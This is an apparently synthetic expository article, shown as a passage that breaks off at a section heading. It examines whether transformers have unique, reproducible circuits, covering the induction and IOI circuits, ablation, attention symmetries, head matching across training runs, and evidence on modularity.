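# Do large transformers have unique, reproducible circuits for distinct cognitive functions?

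## Circuits, and what it would mean for one to be unique

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, the logit, for every token that could come next. Training sets the weights that produce these scores, but it leaves no description of the procedure the network follows when it completes a sentence or adds two numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover such procedures from the weights and from the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes on a given input. They usually explain the network in terms of circuits, which are small parts of it that each carry out one behaviour.

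Researchers have described circuits for copying repeated text, choosing pronouns, comparing years and many other tasks. It is much less clear whether such a circuit is the only one its model has for the task, or whether it would reappear if someone trained the same model again from a different random start. If circuits recur, an explanation from one small model carries over to models that nobody has examined. If they don't, each model and each task needs a separate effort, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) points out.

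### The transformer as a graph

Each token position in a transformer has a vector, called the residual stream, which starts as a numerical code for the token (its embedding) and is updated by addition at every layer. Attention heads and MLPs make these updates. An attention head moves information between positions by reading from the stream at some positions and adding its result to the stream at another. MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons, whose hidden units are the network's neurons) transform the vector at one position at a time. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that the heads in a layer act independently and that each adds its own term to the stream. Researchers can therefore study one head by itself, even though ordinary code computes the whole layer at once.

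Since the stream is only a running sum, the input to any component is the embedding plus the outputs of everything before it. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write this for the layers of a model as

$$y_i = f_i\left(y_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} y_j\right)$$

where $y_0$ is the embedding and $y_i$ is the output of layer $i$. Each term in the sum is an edge from an earlier layer to a later one, and the same expansion works for single heads. The model becomes a directed graph, and a circuit is a subgraph of it: some of the components and some of the edges. These graphs get big. Bhaskar and colleagues split each head into four nodes (a query and a key, which settle where the head attends, a value, which settles what it carries, and an output), and on that count CodeLlama-13B has 3.88 million edges.

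The architecture doesn't separate one function from another, because every edge exists from the start. Small circuits are possible because each head works in a small subspace of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream of a large model can have tens of thousands. Two heads can write to disjoint subspaces and never interact. The trained weights determine which edges matter, and researchers identify those edges by intervening on the network while it runs.

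### Cutting parts out

Ablation, the basic tool, replaces a component's output with something uninformative to see how much worse the model does. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, which is simple but arbitrary, since later components may depend on its usual average. Mean ablation substitutes the average output over a set of inputs. Resampling ablation substitutes the component's output on one other input, usually a sentence that differs just enough to have a different right answer. Rai and colleagues relay an argument for resampling. If a component's activations lie on a circle, their mean lies at the centre, where no real activation falls, and a model that receives that value may fail for reasons unrelated to the task. All three substitutions also work on a single edge, so that only one later component receives the altered value.

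An interchange intervention uses the same kind of substitution to test a claim about what a component does. Suppose we hypothesize that a head carries the position of a repeated name. The hypothesis then predicts how the output should change if we replace the head's activation with the one it has on a second sentence, where the repeated name is in a different position. Ablation can show that the behaviour depends on the head, but not what the head contributes.

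Searching for circuits this way by hand is slow, so several methods automate it. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) starts at the output and works backwards, testing edges one at a time and deleting each edge whose removal changes the task score by less than a set threshold. Edge attribution patching uses a linear approximation to estimate the effect of patching each edge, and keeps the edges with the largest scores. It needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to score all the edges. Edge Pruning attaches an adjustable mask to every edge and uses gradient descent to switch off as many edges as it can while keeping the output close to the full model's.

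None of these methods guarantees the smallest circuit, or the same circuit each time. ACDC's result can change with the order in which it tests edges, and training a mask adds randomness, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. On one standard task, Edge Pruning found a circuit in GPT-2 small (a 2019 language model from OpenAI with 117 million parameters) that was as faithful to the model as the next-best method's circuit and had 2.65 times fewer edges. The two methods therefore found different circuits for the same task in the same trained model.

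### The induction circuit

The simplest well-understood circuit has two attention heads. If a text contains "Mr D urs ley", split into tokens as shown, and later "Mr D" again, a good guess for the next token is "urs". In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it, so the stream at "urs" now contains a trace of "D". In a later layer, the induction head at the second "D" attends to positions whose trace matches the current token. It therefore attends to "urs" and raises that token's logit. The important edge runs from the output of the previous-token head to the key of the induction head. Elhage and colleagues found that this works even on repeated sequences of random tokens, which rules out memorised statistics about which words follow which.

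*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) looks for such heads in larger models, where reading the mechanism off the weights is much harder, so it defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). Two models can both have induction heads by this definition and still have different circuits, because the definition doesn't specify the wiring. Elhage and colleagues mention a second algorithm for induction, available to models that keep position codes in the residual stream. Olsson and colleagues call their evidence causal for small attention-only models and mainly correlational for large ones.

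### Indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small

The other standard example, indirect-object identification (IOI), is much messier. The model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small scores the right name higher 99.3% of the time, and the average gap between the two names' logits is 3.56. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behavior to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads by working back from the output and patching one path at a time. They propose that these heads find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

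- Duplicate-token heads, and induction heads fed by previous-token heads, register at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and pass on where.
- Four S-inhibition heads carry this to the end of the sentence, where they steer the next group away from "John" (S is the subject).
- Three name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
- Two negative name movers push the other way, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes.

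Two of the induction heads also pass the prefix-matching and copying tests on random tokens. Here their output points to the first "John" instead of copying the token that came next, so the same heads take part in two different jobs.

Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once, and the logit gap fell by only 5%. Eight other heads that do not normally move the name to the output now did so. Four of these backup name movers closely resemble the ordinary ones, and the other four attend to the names in different patterns. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network and so encourages redundancy, but they did not test this.

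Their three criteria for judging a circuit are still the usual starting point. $F(C)$ is the average logit gap when everything outside circuit $C$ is ablated, and $F(M)$ is the gap for the full model.

A circuit $C$ is faithful to the model $M$ if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. For the 26-head circuit the difference is 0.46, so it keeps 87% of the model's performance. But a cruder circuit without the backup and negative heads has a difference of only 0.1. We can't choose between the two on faithfulness alone, and if anything the smaller circuit does better on it.

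Completeness is meant to catch such omissions. It requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when the same set of heads $K$ is removed from both, for every $K$. Wang and colleagues motivate it with a toy model containing two separate circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, each of which gives the right answer alone. $C_1$ is perfectly faithful, but removing it from both the circuit and the model leaves the circuit empty while the model still answers correctly through $C_2$. The IOI circuit did well when they chose $K$ at random or removed a whole class of heads. However, a greedy search for the worst $K$ found a mismatch of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit gap, so even this very careful account fails the hardest of these tests.

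Minimality requires that every head in the circuit make a real difference once some suitable set of other heads is removed. All 26 heads pass, though some have an effect of barely 1%.

The account also correctly predicts some of the model's errors. If the model works by detecting duplicate names, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause mistakes. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raises the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra "John" in the same place doesn't raise it. Wang and colleagues concede that one could have found these examples without the circuit.

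### Three questions, not one

Whether a task has a unique circuit can mean at least three things. Does one trained model have only one circuit for the task? Does another run, trained from scratch with the same recipe but a different random seed, have the same circuit? Do different functions use different circuits? Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others, as an invented example with two tasks, T and U, and two runs shows. Each letter in the example stands for a circuit, the same letter in both runs means the same circuit, and "P or Q" means that either circuit is enough alone.

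| What is true | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only that each model has one circuit per task | T: P; U: P | T: Q; U: Q |
| Only that the circuits return in another run | T: P or Q; U: P or Q | T: P or Q; U: P or Q |
| Only that the two tasks use different circuits | T: P or Q; U: R or S | T: V or W; U: X or Y |

Published results usually address one question at a time. The backup name movers were found in a single trained network, so we don't know whether GPT-2 small would have them again after retraining. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that three models of about a billion parameters each use a different main group of heads for IOI. Ablating previous-token heads lowered one model's performance by 82 percentage points, while the corresponding ablation in OLMo did no damage. But the three models differ in architecture, so this doesn't test retraining either.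 *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) found limited overlap between circuits for grammar and circuits for arithmetic. This is evidence about whether the functions are separate, but each function could still have several possible circuits.

### What has to be settled before "unique" means anything

All three questions also depend on five choices about what counts as a circuit.

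The task distribution comes first, because studies of IOI use different sets of sentences. Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates, and Bhaskar and colleagues ran one version with a single template and another with 30. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses an equal mix of the two possible name orders and keeps only sentences that the model gets right. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task. In all three models it tested, some pairs of IOI variants had circuits that each failed on the other's sentences. These pairs still had a median edge overlap of 0.45, against 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, so shared edges are a weak guide to shared function. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced single prompts in four languages and found that the traces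 group by template first and by language second, so what a researcher calls the IOI circuit may be an average over several circuits.

Whether a task appears to have its own circuit can depend on the size of the parts being compared. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured the overlap between circuits for six tasks, on a scale where 1 means identical. Using whole components and one common attribution method, any two tasks in the Gemma-2 models scored between 0.62 and 1.00, and the circuits for Boolean logic and IOI were identical. Using neurons, overlap was at most 0.19 in every model, except for one pair of closely related tasks.

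The choice of intervention determines what information is removed. Wang and colleagues took their averages over sentences with three unrelated names, because averages over ordinary IOI sentences would have kept the information that a name occurs twice. In that case, the heads that detect duplicates might well have looked unnecessary.

Studies also use different thresholds for which parts to include in a circuit. Some keep a fixed share of the highest-scoring parts, such as the top 2.5% or 5%, and others require the circuit to reach a given level of performance. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tightening one cut-off reduced the average overlap between tasks from about 0.38 to nearly zero under one of the attribution methods, simply because the circuits shrank.

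The last choice is whether only minimal circuits count. If they don't, uniqueness fails trivially, since adding an idle head to a circuit gives another circuit. But "minimal" has two senses. In the plainer one, a circuit is minimal if removing anything from it lowers its faithfulness below the chosen threshold. By that standard, the toy model above has two minimal circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$. By Wang and colleagues' criteria, the same model has one, the union of both, because each part matters once the other circuit is removed. Comparing runs requires a further rule, since two runs can differ only in the order of their heads.

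There are four competing views. The modular view is that distinct functions occupy distinct parts of a model, so each has its own circuit. The universality hypothesis is that different models trained on similar data learn the same features (the input properties they represent) and the same circuits. A third view is that a single model contains many different circuits for the same task, and the one a researcher reports depends on how they searched. A fourth is that the circuits differ but are several ways of carrying out one mechanism, in which case researchers should compare the computation across models, not the list of heads.

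## Which differences between trained transformers are only relabelling

Two runs of the same training recipe end with different weights, but some of the differences don't affect what the models compute. For example, swapping two attention heads within a layer, along with all their weights, leaves the model's output the same on every input. A change of weights that never alters the output is called a symmetry. Before asking whether a circuit reappears in another run, we have to discount the differences due to symmetries, and only those.

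### What the attention formula leaves free

Let $X$ be the residual stream as a layer reads it, with one row per token position. An attention layer with $h$ heads adds

$$\mathrm{Attn}(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \mathrm{softmax}\left(XW_i^Q\,(XW_i^K)^\top\right) X\,W_i^V W_i^O$$

to the stream. (This leaves out a constant scale and the mask that stops heads attending to later positions.) In each head, the query matrix $W^Q$ and the key matrix $W^K$ produce a score for every pair of positions. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, and these weights are the head's attention pattern. The value matrix $W^V$ and the output matrix $W^O$ determine what the head copies from the positions it attends to.

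Each attention layer sums the outputs of its heads, so the order of the heads is arbitrary. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so its heads can be ordered in $(12!)^{12}$, or about $10^{104}$, ways without changing what the model computes.

There is also freedom inside each head. Take any invertible matrix $M$, multiply the query matrix by $M$, and multiply the key matrix by the transpose of its inverse, $M^{-\top}$. The scores depend only on the product of the two matrices, and there $M$ cancels:

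$$(W^Q M)(W^K M^{-\top})^\top = W^Q M M^{-1} (W^K)^\top = W^Q (W^K)^\top$$

The value and output matrices allow the same change of basis with a second invertible matrix $N$, since $(W^V N)(N^{-1} W^O) = W^V W^O$. Each head in GPT-2 small is 64 dimensions wide, so $M$ and $N$ have 4,096 free entries each. Across all 144 heads, one could choose about 1.2 million numbers freely without changing the model's outputs.

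Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, calculates what fraction of the query and key weights is redundant in this sense. For a single head as wide as the residual stream, the fraction is half. With $H$ heads of the usual narrower width, it falls to $1/(2H)$, or 1/24 for GPT-2 small. Morrow also proves that some bias terms have no effect. For instance, a bias on the keys shifts every score in a row by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the shift.

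Two attention layers can almost never compute the same function in any other way, according to a theorem that *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates from earlier work. The theorem assumes that every matrix has full rank and that no two heads in a layer share the same product $W^Q(W^K)^\top$. Under these assumptions, two layers that compute the same function have the same number of heads and differ only by a reordering of the heads and by matrices like $M$ and $N$.

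The condition about shared products is needed because one head can be split into two. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that a head is equivalent to two heads with its attention pattern, where one writes a share $\alpha$ of the original output and the other writes the remaining $1-\alpha$. Training is very unlikely to produce an exact split, but approximate splits are a real possibility, and they complicate pairing heads one to one. The theorem also covers only a single layer, and Tran and colleagues know of no complete list of symmetries for a deep model.

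### MLPs, normalisation and position encoding

An MLP applies the same nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so we can reorder the neurons without changing its output, as long as we reorder their incoming and outgoing weights to match. Some newer models use gated MLPs, which multiply two branches together. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) notes that in these MLPs we can also scale up a neuron's ungated branch if we scale down its outgoing weights by the same factor.

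The coordinates of the residual stream may also be arbitrary, depending on how the model normalises the stream before each layer reads it. RMSNorm divides the vector at each position by its root-mean-square size, which a rotation doesn't change. We can therefore rotate the whole stream by an orthogonal matrix $G$ without changing the model's output, provided that every component that writes to the stream writes in the rotated coordinates and every component that reads from it undoes the rotation. All layers share the stream, so they must all use the same $G$.

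LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, first subtracts the average of the coordinates. That singles out one direction in the stream, so reordering the coordinates preserves the model's function but a general rotation doesn't. Subtracting the average is linear, so one can fold it into the neighbouring weight matrices, along with LayerNorm's learned scales and biases. The rewritten model computes the same function with a plain RMSNorm, and its stream can be rotated freely.

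Rotary position encoding removes most of the freedom in the queries and keys. GPT-2 adds a position code to the embedding, which changes the input to the first layer but not the attention formula. Most recent models instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. The score between positions $m$ and $n$ then contains a rotation matrix $R_{m-n}$ between the two weight matrices:

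$$x_m\, W^Q R_{m-n} (W^K)^\top x_n^\top$$

Now $M$ and its inverse cancel only if $M$ commutes with every such rotation. $R_{m-n}$ rotates the coordinates in pairs, so $M$ may rotate and rescale each pair but can't mix one pair with another. Tran and colleagues prove that no other choice of $M$ works. In a head with 64 dimensions, this leaves $M$ with 64 free numbers instead of 4,096, while the freedom in the head's values and outputs is unchanged. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which uses symmetries to make models easier to store at low precision, doesn't use the remaining query–key rotations because there are too few of them to help.

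Grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values, further limits the possible relabellings. *GaugeQuant* notes that all heads in a group must use the same value–output rotation. Heads can be reordered within a group, and whole groups can be swapped, but a single head can't move to another group. A layer with 32 query heads in eight groups of four therefore has $8!\,(4!)^8$ orderings, about $4 \times 10^{15}$, compared with about $3 \times 10^{35}$ if each head had its own keys and values.

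Relabelling doesn't change a head's attention pattern or how much ablating the head worsens the model's performance, so we can compare both directly across runs. Raw weight matrices are unsafe to compare this way because relabelling can change them. The products $W^Q(W^K)^\top$ and $W^V W^O$ are better, but they still depend on the coordinates of the residual stream, so two runs with the same heads could look unrelated until we rotate one stream to match the other.

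### The same circuit under different labels

In this example, two runs of a model with two layers and two heads per layer have both learned the induction circuit, in which a previous-token head feeds the key of an induction head. The label 1.0 means head 0 of layer 1, and so on.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Induction head | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Heads outside the circuit | 0.1 and 1.0 | 0.0 and 1.1 |

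Swapping the heads in both layers, which is one of the model's four possible orderings, maps the circuit in Run A exactly onto the circuit in Run B and raises their overlap from 0 to 1. Without the swap, the two circuits have no heads in common, and the edge from 0.0 to 1.1 in Run A has no counterpart in Run B. Head numbers are arbitrary in each run, so any study that compares them without first matching the heads will underestimate the agreement between circuits.

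Comparing circuits as bare graphs, with no labels at all, is far too loose a test. As a graph, the induction circuit is two nodes joined by an arrow. So is a duplicate-token head feeding an S-inhibition head, which is part of the IOI circuit and does something quite different. Any chain of two heads would match any other, so nearly all small circuits would count as "universal".

What we need is a match that respects both the wiring and the jobs of the parts. A role-preserving isomorphism between circuits $C$ and $C'$ is a one-to-one map $\varphi$ from the components of $C$ to those of $C'$ that satisfies two conditions:

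- $C$ has an edge from $u$ to $v$ exactly when $C'$ has an edge from $\varphi(u)$ to $\varphi(v)$, and both edges feed the same input of the receiving head (its query, key or value).
- $\varphi(u)$ does the same thing in its model as $u$ does in its own.

The second condition is the hard one, because someone has to decide how similar is similar enough. Independently trained runs would almost never pass if their weights had to match exactly up to symmetry. A workable version requires similar attention patterns and similar effects on the output, within some tolerance, over a shared set of inputs. Comparing attention patterns alone would be too lenient, because some of the backup name movers in GPT-2 small would then count as ordinary name movers. The behavioural test for induction heads is looser still, since it doesn't check how the heads are connected. Two researchers comparing the same pair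 of runs could disagree about whether the circuit recurred because they set different tolerances.

The definition allows matched heads to be in different layers, although moving a head to another layer is generally not a symmetry, because it changes what the model computes. If we moved the previous-token head of Run A from layer 0 to layer 1, the induction circuit would break, because all heads in a layer read the stream before any of them writes to it, so the induction head in layer 1 could no longer use the previous-token head's output. In a deeper model, the moved head would also receive different inputs, and any component it no longer precedes would lose its output. One run might have its induction circuit in layers 2 and 5 and another in layers 4 and 6. It seems right to count these as the same circuit, even though no relabelling turns one model into the other.

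The $10^{104}$ orderings of GPT-2 small's heads only relabel its circuits and don't change how many it has for a task. Each reordering maps every circuit to an equally faithful one in the relabelled model, so a model with exactly one minimal circuit still has exactly one.

### Pairing the heads of two runs

In real runs nobody knows in advance which head corresponds to which, and independently trained heads are never exact copies. Researchers therefore compute a cost for every possible pair of heads in a layer and look for a cheap pairing. Theus and colleagues, after rotating the residual streams into line, add up the squared differences between the two products that define a head:

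$$c_{ij} = \left\| QK_i^{A} - QK_j^{B} \right\|^2 + \left\| OV_i^{A} - OV_j^{B} \right\|^2$$

Here $QK$ stands for $W^Q(W^K)^\top$, $OV$ for $W^V W^O$, and $A$ and $B$ for the two models. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing of heads with the smallest total mismatch. For $h$ heads, it does this in on the order of $h^3$ steps, without trying all $h!$ orderings.

The simpler alternative, best match, pairs each head in one run with the most similar head in the other, even if that head is already paired. The two rules can give very different results. Suppose a layer of Run A has two previous-token heads, while the same layer of Run B has one previous-token head and one head that does something unrelated. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, suppose previous-token heads score 0.9 with each other and every other pair scores 0.1. Best match from A to B gives an average of 0.9, because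 both heads in A are paired with the previous-token head in B. One-to-one matching gives 0.5, as does best match from B to A.

Best match pairs each head with the most similar head in the other run, so its average can never be lower than that of one-to-one matching on the same similarities. However, it can hide that a head in the other run has no counterpart. If two near-identical heads in Run A share the work that one head does in the other run, one-to-one matching will pair one of them with an unrelated head, which lowers the score over a difference that hardly matters to the computation. One-to-one matching is still the right default for testing a role-preserving isomorphism, but a poor score should prompt a check for split heads. Figures for head similarity across seeds mean little without the matching rule used to calculate them.

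Tran and colleagues compared their pairing of heads with all 24 possible orderings, which was feasible because their test models had only four heads per layer. They retrained the first attention layer of six-layer image and text models from new random weights, aligned pairs of the resulting layers, and averaged their weights. Their pairing usually wasn't the best of the 24, with an average rank for loss between 2 and 5, but it closed more than 95% of the gap in loss between no alignment and the best ordering. Reordering the heads alone left about 60% to 90% of the excess loss from averaging, while also aligning the matrices inside each head left only 7% to 11%.

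### Averaging two aligned models

That experiment used a common test of whether an alignment has worked. Align two trained models, average their weights, and see whether the mixture still works. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the aligned weights and $L$ is the loss, the loss barrier is

$$B = \max_{0 \le \lambda \le 1} \Big[ L\big(\lambda\theta_A + (1-\lambda)\theta_B\big) - \lambda L(\theta_A) - (1-\lambda) L(\theta_B) \Big]$$

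The loss barrier is the most that the loss rises above the straight line between the two original models' losses. Models with a barrier close to zero are linearly mode connected. For a language model, the exponential of the loss is the perplexity, roughly the number of tokens over which the model spreads its prediction. A barrier of 0.41 multiplies perplexity by about 1.5 at the worst point.

Theus and colleagues trained small Vision Transformers (transformers that classify images) from four random seeds, and two GPT-2-style language models, each with six layers and eight heads per layer. To align the models, they reordered heads and neurons and rotated the residual stream, comparing heads by their products so that $M$ and $N$ cancelled. Their weight matching method uses no data and makes the weights of the two models as similar as possible. Learned matching starts from that result and trains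 the alignment by gradient descent on the loss of the mixed model.

Li and Shen took public pairs of much larger models, including Pythia (a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI) and OLMo-7B from the Allen Institute for AI. They added a rescaling of the residual stream, trained the matrices inside each head, and transformed both models instead of one. They prove that transforming both adds no freedom in principle, but it made the optimisation easier and lowered the barriers. The first three rows below are from Theus and colleagues, and the others are from Li and Shen.

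| Models | No alignment | Weight matching | Best learned alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 2.46 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Six-layer GPT-2 style | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| ViT-Large, ImageNet | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | not reported | 0.18 |
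| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | not reported | 1.53 |

Much of the reduction in the barrier comes from rotating the residual stream. When Theus and colleagues allowed only a reordering of its coordinates, the barrier for the GPT-2 style models was 1.58, compared with 0.41 when they allowed rotations. For Pythia-160M, Li and Shen found that leaving the query–key matrices out of the alignment made no difference to the barrier, while leaving out the value–output matrices doubled it to 0.37. This is consistent with the algebra, since Pythia's rotary encoding limits how far the query–key matrices can change without changing what the model computes.

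Tran and colleagues had less success. Averaging after alignment generally worked when they retrained only the attention layers, but when they retrained the entire model it worked only on small datasets. It failed on ImageNet and on three larger text collections, even though they tried many head orderings and seeds. The conflict with Li and Shen may be mostly due to a difference in method. Tran and colleagues align the weights without rotating the residual stream, and the table shows that weight matching does poorly on large models even with a rotation. They also note that nobody can certify that an alignment is the best possible, so failing to find a low barrier doesn't prove that none exists.

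The Pythia pairs also don't isolate the effect of retraining, because one model in each pair was trained on the original text and the other on a version with duplicates removed. Li and Shen don't say whether the two models started from the same random weights.

### Whether a low barrier means the same circuits

A low barrier shows that averaging the aligned weights loses little performance on the test data. Li and Shen suggest further that large models are versions of one another related by symmetry, rather than isolated endpoints, and that training converges on functionally similar solutions. If this were true of the models' parts as well as of whole models, it would strongly support the universality hypothesis. But low barriers don't imply that it is, as a small example shows.

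Two models might differ only in the output matrices of two heads in one layer. At the end of an IOI sentence, head 1 attends to the name that occurs only once, and head 2 attends to whichever name came first. Both heads would copy the name they attend to in the same way, but head 2's output matrix is zero in model A, and head 1's is zero in model B. On sentences where the unrepeated name comes first, such as "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", each model's active head attends to "Mary" and writes the same vector $y$ to the stream. Interpolating between the two models' weights gives $\lambda y + (1-\lambda) y = y$, so the barrier on these sentences is exactly zero. Yet ablating head 1 destroys the behaviour in model A and has no effect in model B. The models aren't relabellings of each other either, because they give different answers when "John" comes first.

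Broader test data would reveal the difference between this particular pair, but the barrier can still understate such differences because it is an average over all tokens, and most circuits matter for very few of them. If a behaviour decides one token in 10,000 and averaging the weights raises the loss on that token by 5, the overall loss rises by 0.0005. A barrier of 0.18 is therefore compatible with many broken circuits.

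Li and Shen's follow-up suggests that mixing damages some capabilities. They tested the mixed Pythia models on multiple-choice questions. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the original 410M model scored 81.5% and the mixture scored 60.0%. On PIQA, where guessing between the two options gives 50%, accuracy fell from 66.4% to 55.7%, barely above the 55.4% from averaging without alignment. The 1B model's accuracy fell by a similar amount, despite a barrier of only 0.23.

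The barriers reported for language models may also be too low. Li and Shen trained the alignments on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the barriers on held-out text from the same collection. The two Pythia-6.9B models have perplexities of about 13 there, but a mixture of nine parts of one and one part of the other reaches 9.7. Relabelling can't improve a model, and adding a tenth of an equally good model is unlikely to improve it this much. More likely, training the alignment also adapted the mixture to WikiText.

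The pairing of heads is even weaker evidence. In both papers it comes from weight matching, and learned matching leaves it essentially unchanged. For the Pythia models, weight matching barely lowered the barrier, and it raised the barrier for two model sizes. The later drop came from adjusting continuous matrices while the pairing stayed fixed, so it gives little independent reason to believe that the paired heads do the same job.

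A high barrier is also weak evidence that circuits differ. The search may have failed to find a good alignment, or the two runs may have the same circuit at different depths, and no symmetry can move heads between layers. A more direct test would find a circuit in one run, use the head pairing to map it onto the other, ablate everything outside it there, and measure its faithfulness. None of the three papers on averaging did this; they all evaluated whole models by loss or accuracy.

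## The view that distinct functions occupy distinct parts of a model

On the modular view, a language model handles grammar with one set of components, arithmetic with another, and reasoning about people with a third. The best evidence for it comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), which measured how much neurons matter for each of 46 tasks in six large models. Tasks of the same kind shared far more neurons than tasks of different kinds, and disabling the neurons for one task mostly harmed performance on tasks of the same kind. A model can have stable modules without having unique circuits, so these results don't show that each function has its own circuit.

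### A hypothesis from neuroscience

The human brain has a language network, a set of regions that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of non-words. These regions respond to both grammar and word meaning, in reading and in listening. They play little part in arithmetic, music or theory of mind (working out what other people believe and want). Building on this work, *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes formal linguistic competence (getting the form of language right) from functional competence (using language to achieve something in the world). Functional competence draws on reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

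Language models at the time were much better at the formal side than at the functional side. Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues suggested that models might improve if the two were as separate as they are in the brain, either because designers built the separation in or because it emerged during training. The hypothesis therefore began as a proposal for better models, and whether existing models are already modular is a separate question. The answer doesn't depend on the neuroscience being right, which is just as well, since some neuroscientists dispute this account of the language network, as Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) note in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*

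### Modules inferred from activations

Neuroscientists find the language network with a localizer. They scan a person's brain under contrasting conditions, such as reading sentences and reading lists of non-words, and keep the regions that respond more to the sentences. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same idea to language models. They picked the units whose activations differed most between sentences and non-word lists. Setting those units to zero made the models worse at language tasks, and the units predicted brain recordings better than random units did. The results for reasoning were mixed.

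Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed up on reasoning in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, using 11 language models and five models that also take images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Their theory-of-mind localizer contrasted ten stories about false beliefs with ten about photographs that no longer match reality, and their mathematics localizer contrasted hard sums with easy ones. They then zeroed the 1% of units that responded most, the 1% that responded least, or a random 1%.

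The results were close to the opposite of what modularity predicts. Zeroing the most responsive units did no significantly greater damage than zeroing the others. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, zeroing the least responsive units did the most damage. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, the units from the mathematics localizer mattered more than those from the theory-of-mind localizer.

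This failure may be due to the method. Hanna and colleagues point out that some units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. A search for large differences in activation tends to pick up these outliers, and zeroing them can wreck a model whatever their function. The positive result for language might also come from outliers.

The choice of units is also a problem. Jamaa and colleagues used coordinates of the residual stream, but the axes there are arbitrary in models with RMSNorm, such as theirs. The architecture therefore gives no reason for a function to line up with single coordinates, although training may still favour some of them. Neurons inside an MLP are a safer choice because relabelling can only reorder or rescale them.

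Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, dropped the predefined contrasts altogether. They ran 7,000 prompts through three Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and recorded how strongly each MLP neuron $u$ responded to each prompt $s$, which gives a table of normalised activations $A_{u,s}$. Their algorithm sorts the neurons into $K$ groups $U_1, \dots, U_K$ and the prompts into matching groups $S_1, \dots, S_K$, so as to maximise the product of

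$$\xi = \frac{\sum_k \sum_{u \in U_k,\, s \in S_k} A_{u,s}}{\sum_k |U_k||S_k|} \qquad \text{and} \qquad B = \frac{K}{\sum_k \frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}$$

The first factor is the average activation of neurons on the prompts in their own group. The second penalises very small groups. The algorithm moves one neuron or prompt at a time, choosing the move that increases the product most, and stops when no move increases it.

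The resulting groups had recognisable themes, such as programming, mathematics and writing. Raising $K$ from 10 to 20 split the programming group into more specialised ones. To check that the groups carry information, Yu and colleagues averaged the activations within each group and trained a linear classifier to predict which of seven categories a new prompt belonged to. With 15 groups in the 7B model, the classifier was right 82% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

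But this is weak evidence for modularity. The algorithm must put every neuron in exactly one group, so the groups can't overlap, and it would return $K$ groups for any table of numbers. K-means, an ordinary clustering method, reached 79% on the same test, which suggests that a prompt's topic is easy to recover from many different groupings. Some groups reflect the style of the prompt, such as short direct queries or text in languages other than English, more than any cognitive function. Most importantly, Yu and colleagues report no ablations, so we don't know whether the programming neurons are needed for programming.

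### Circuits for grammar and for everything else

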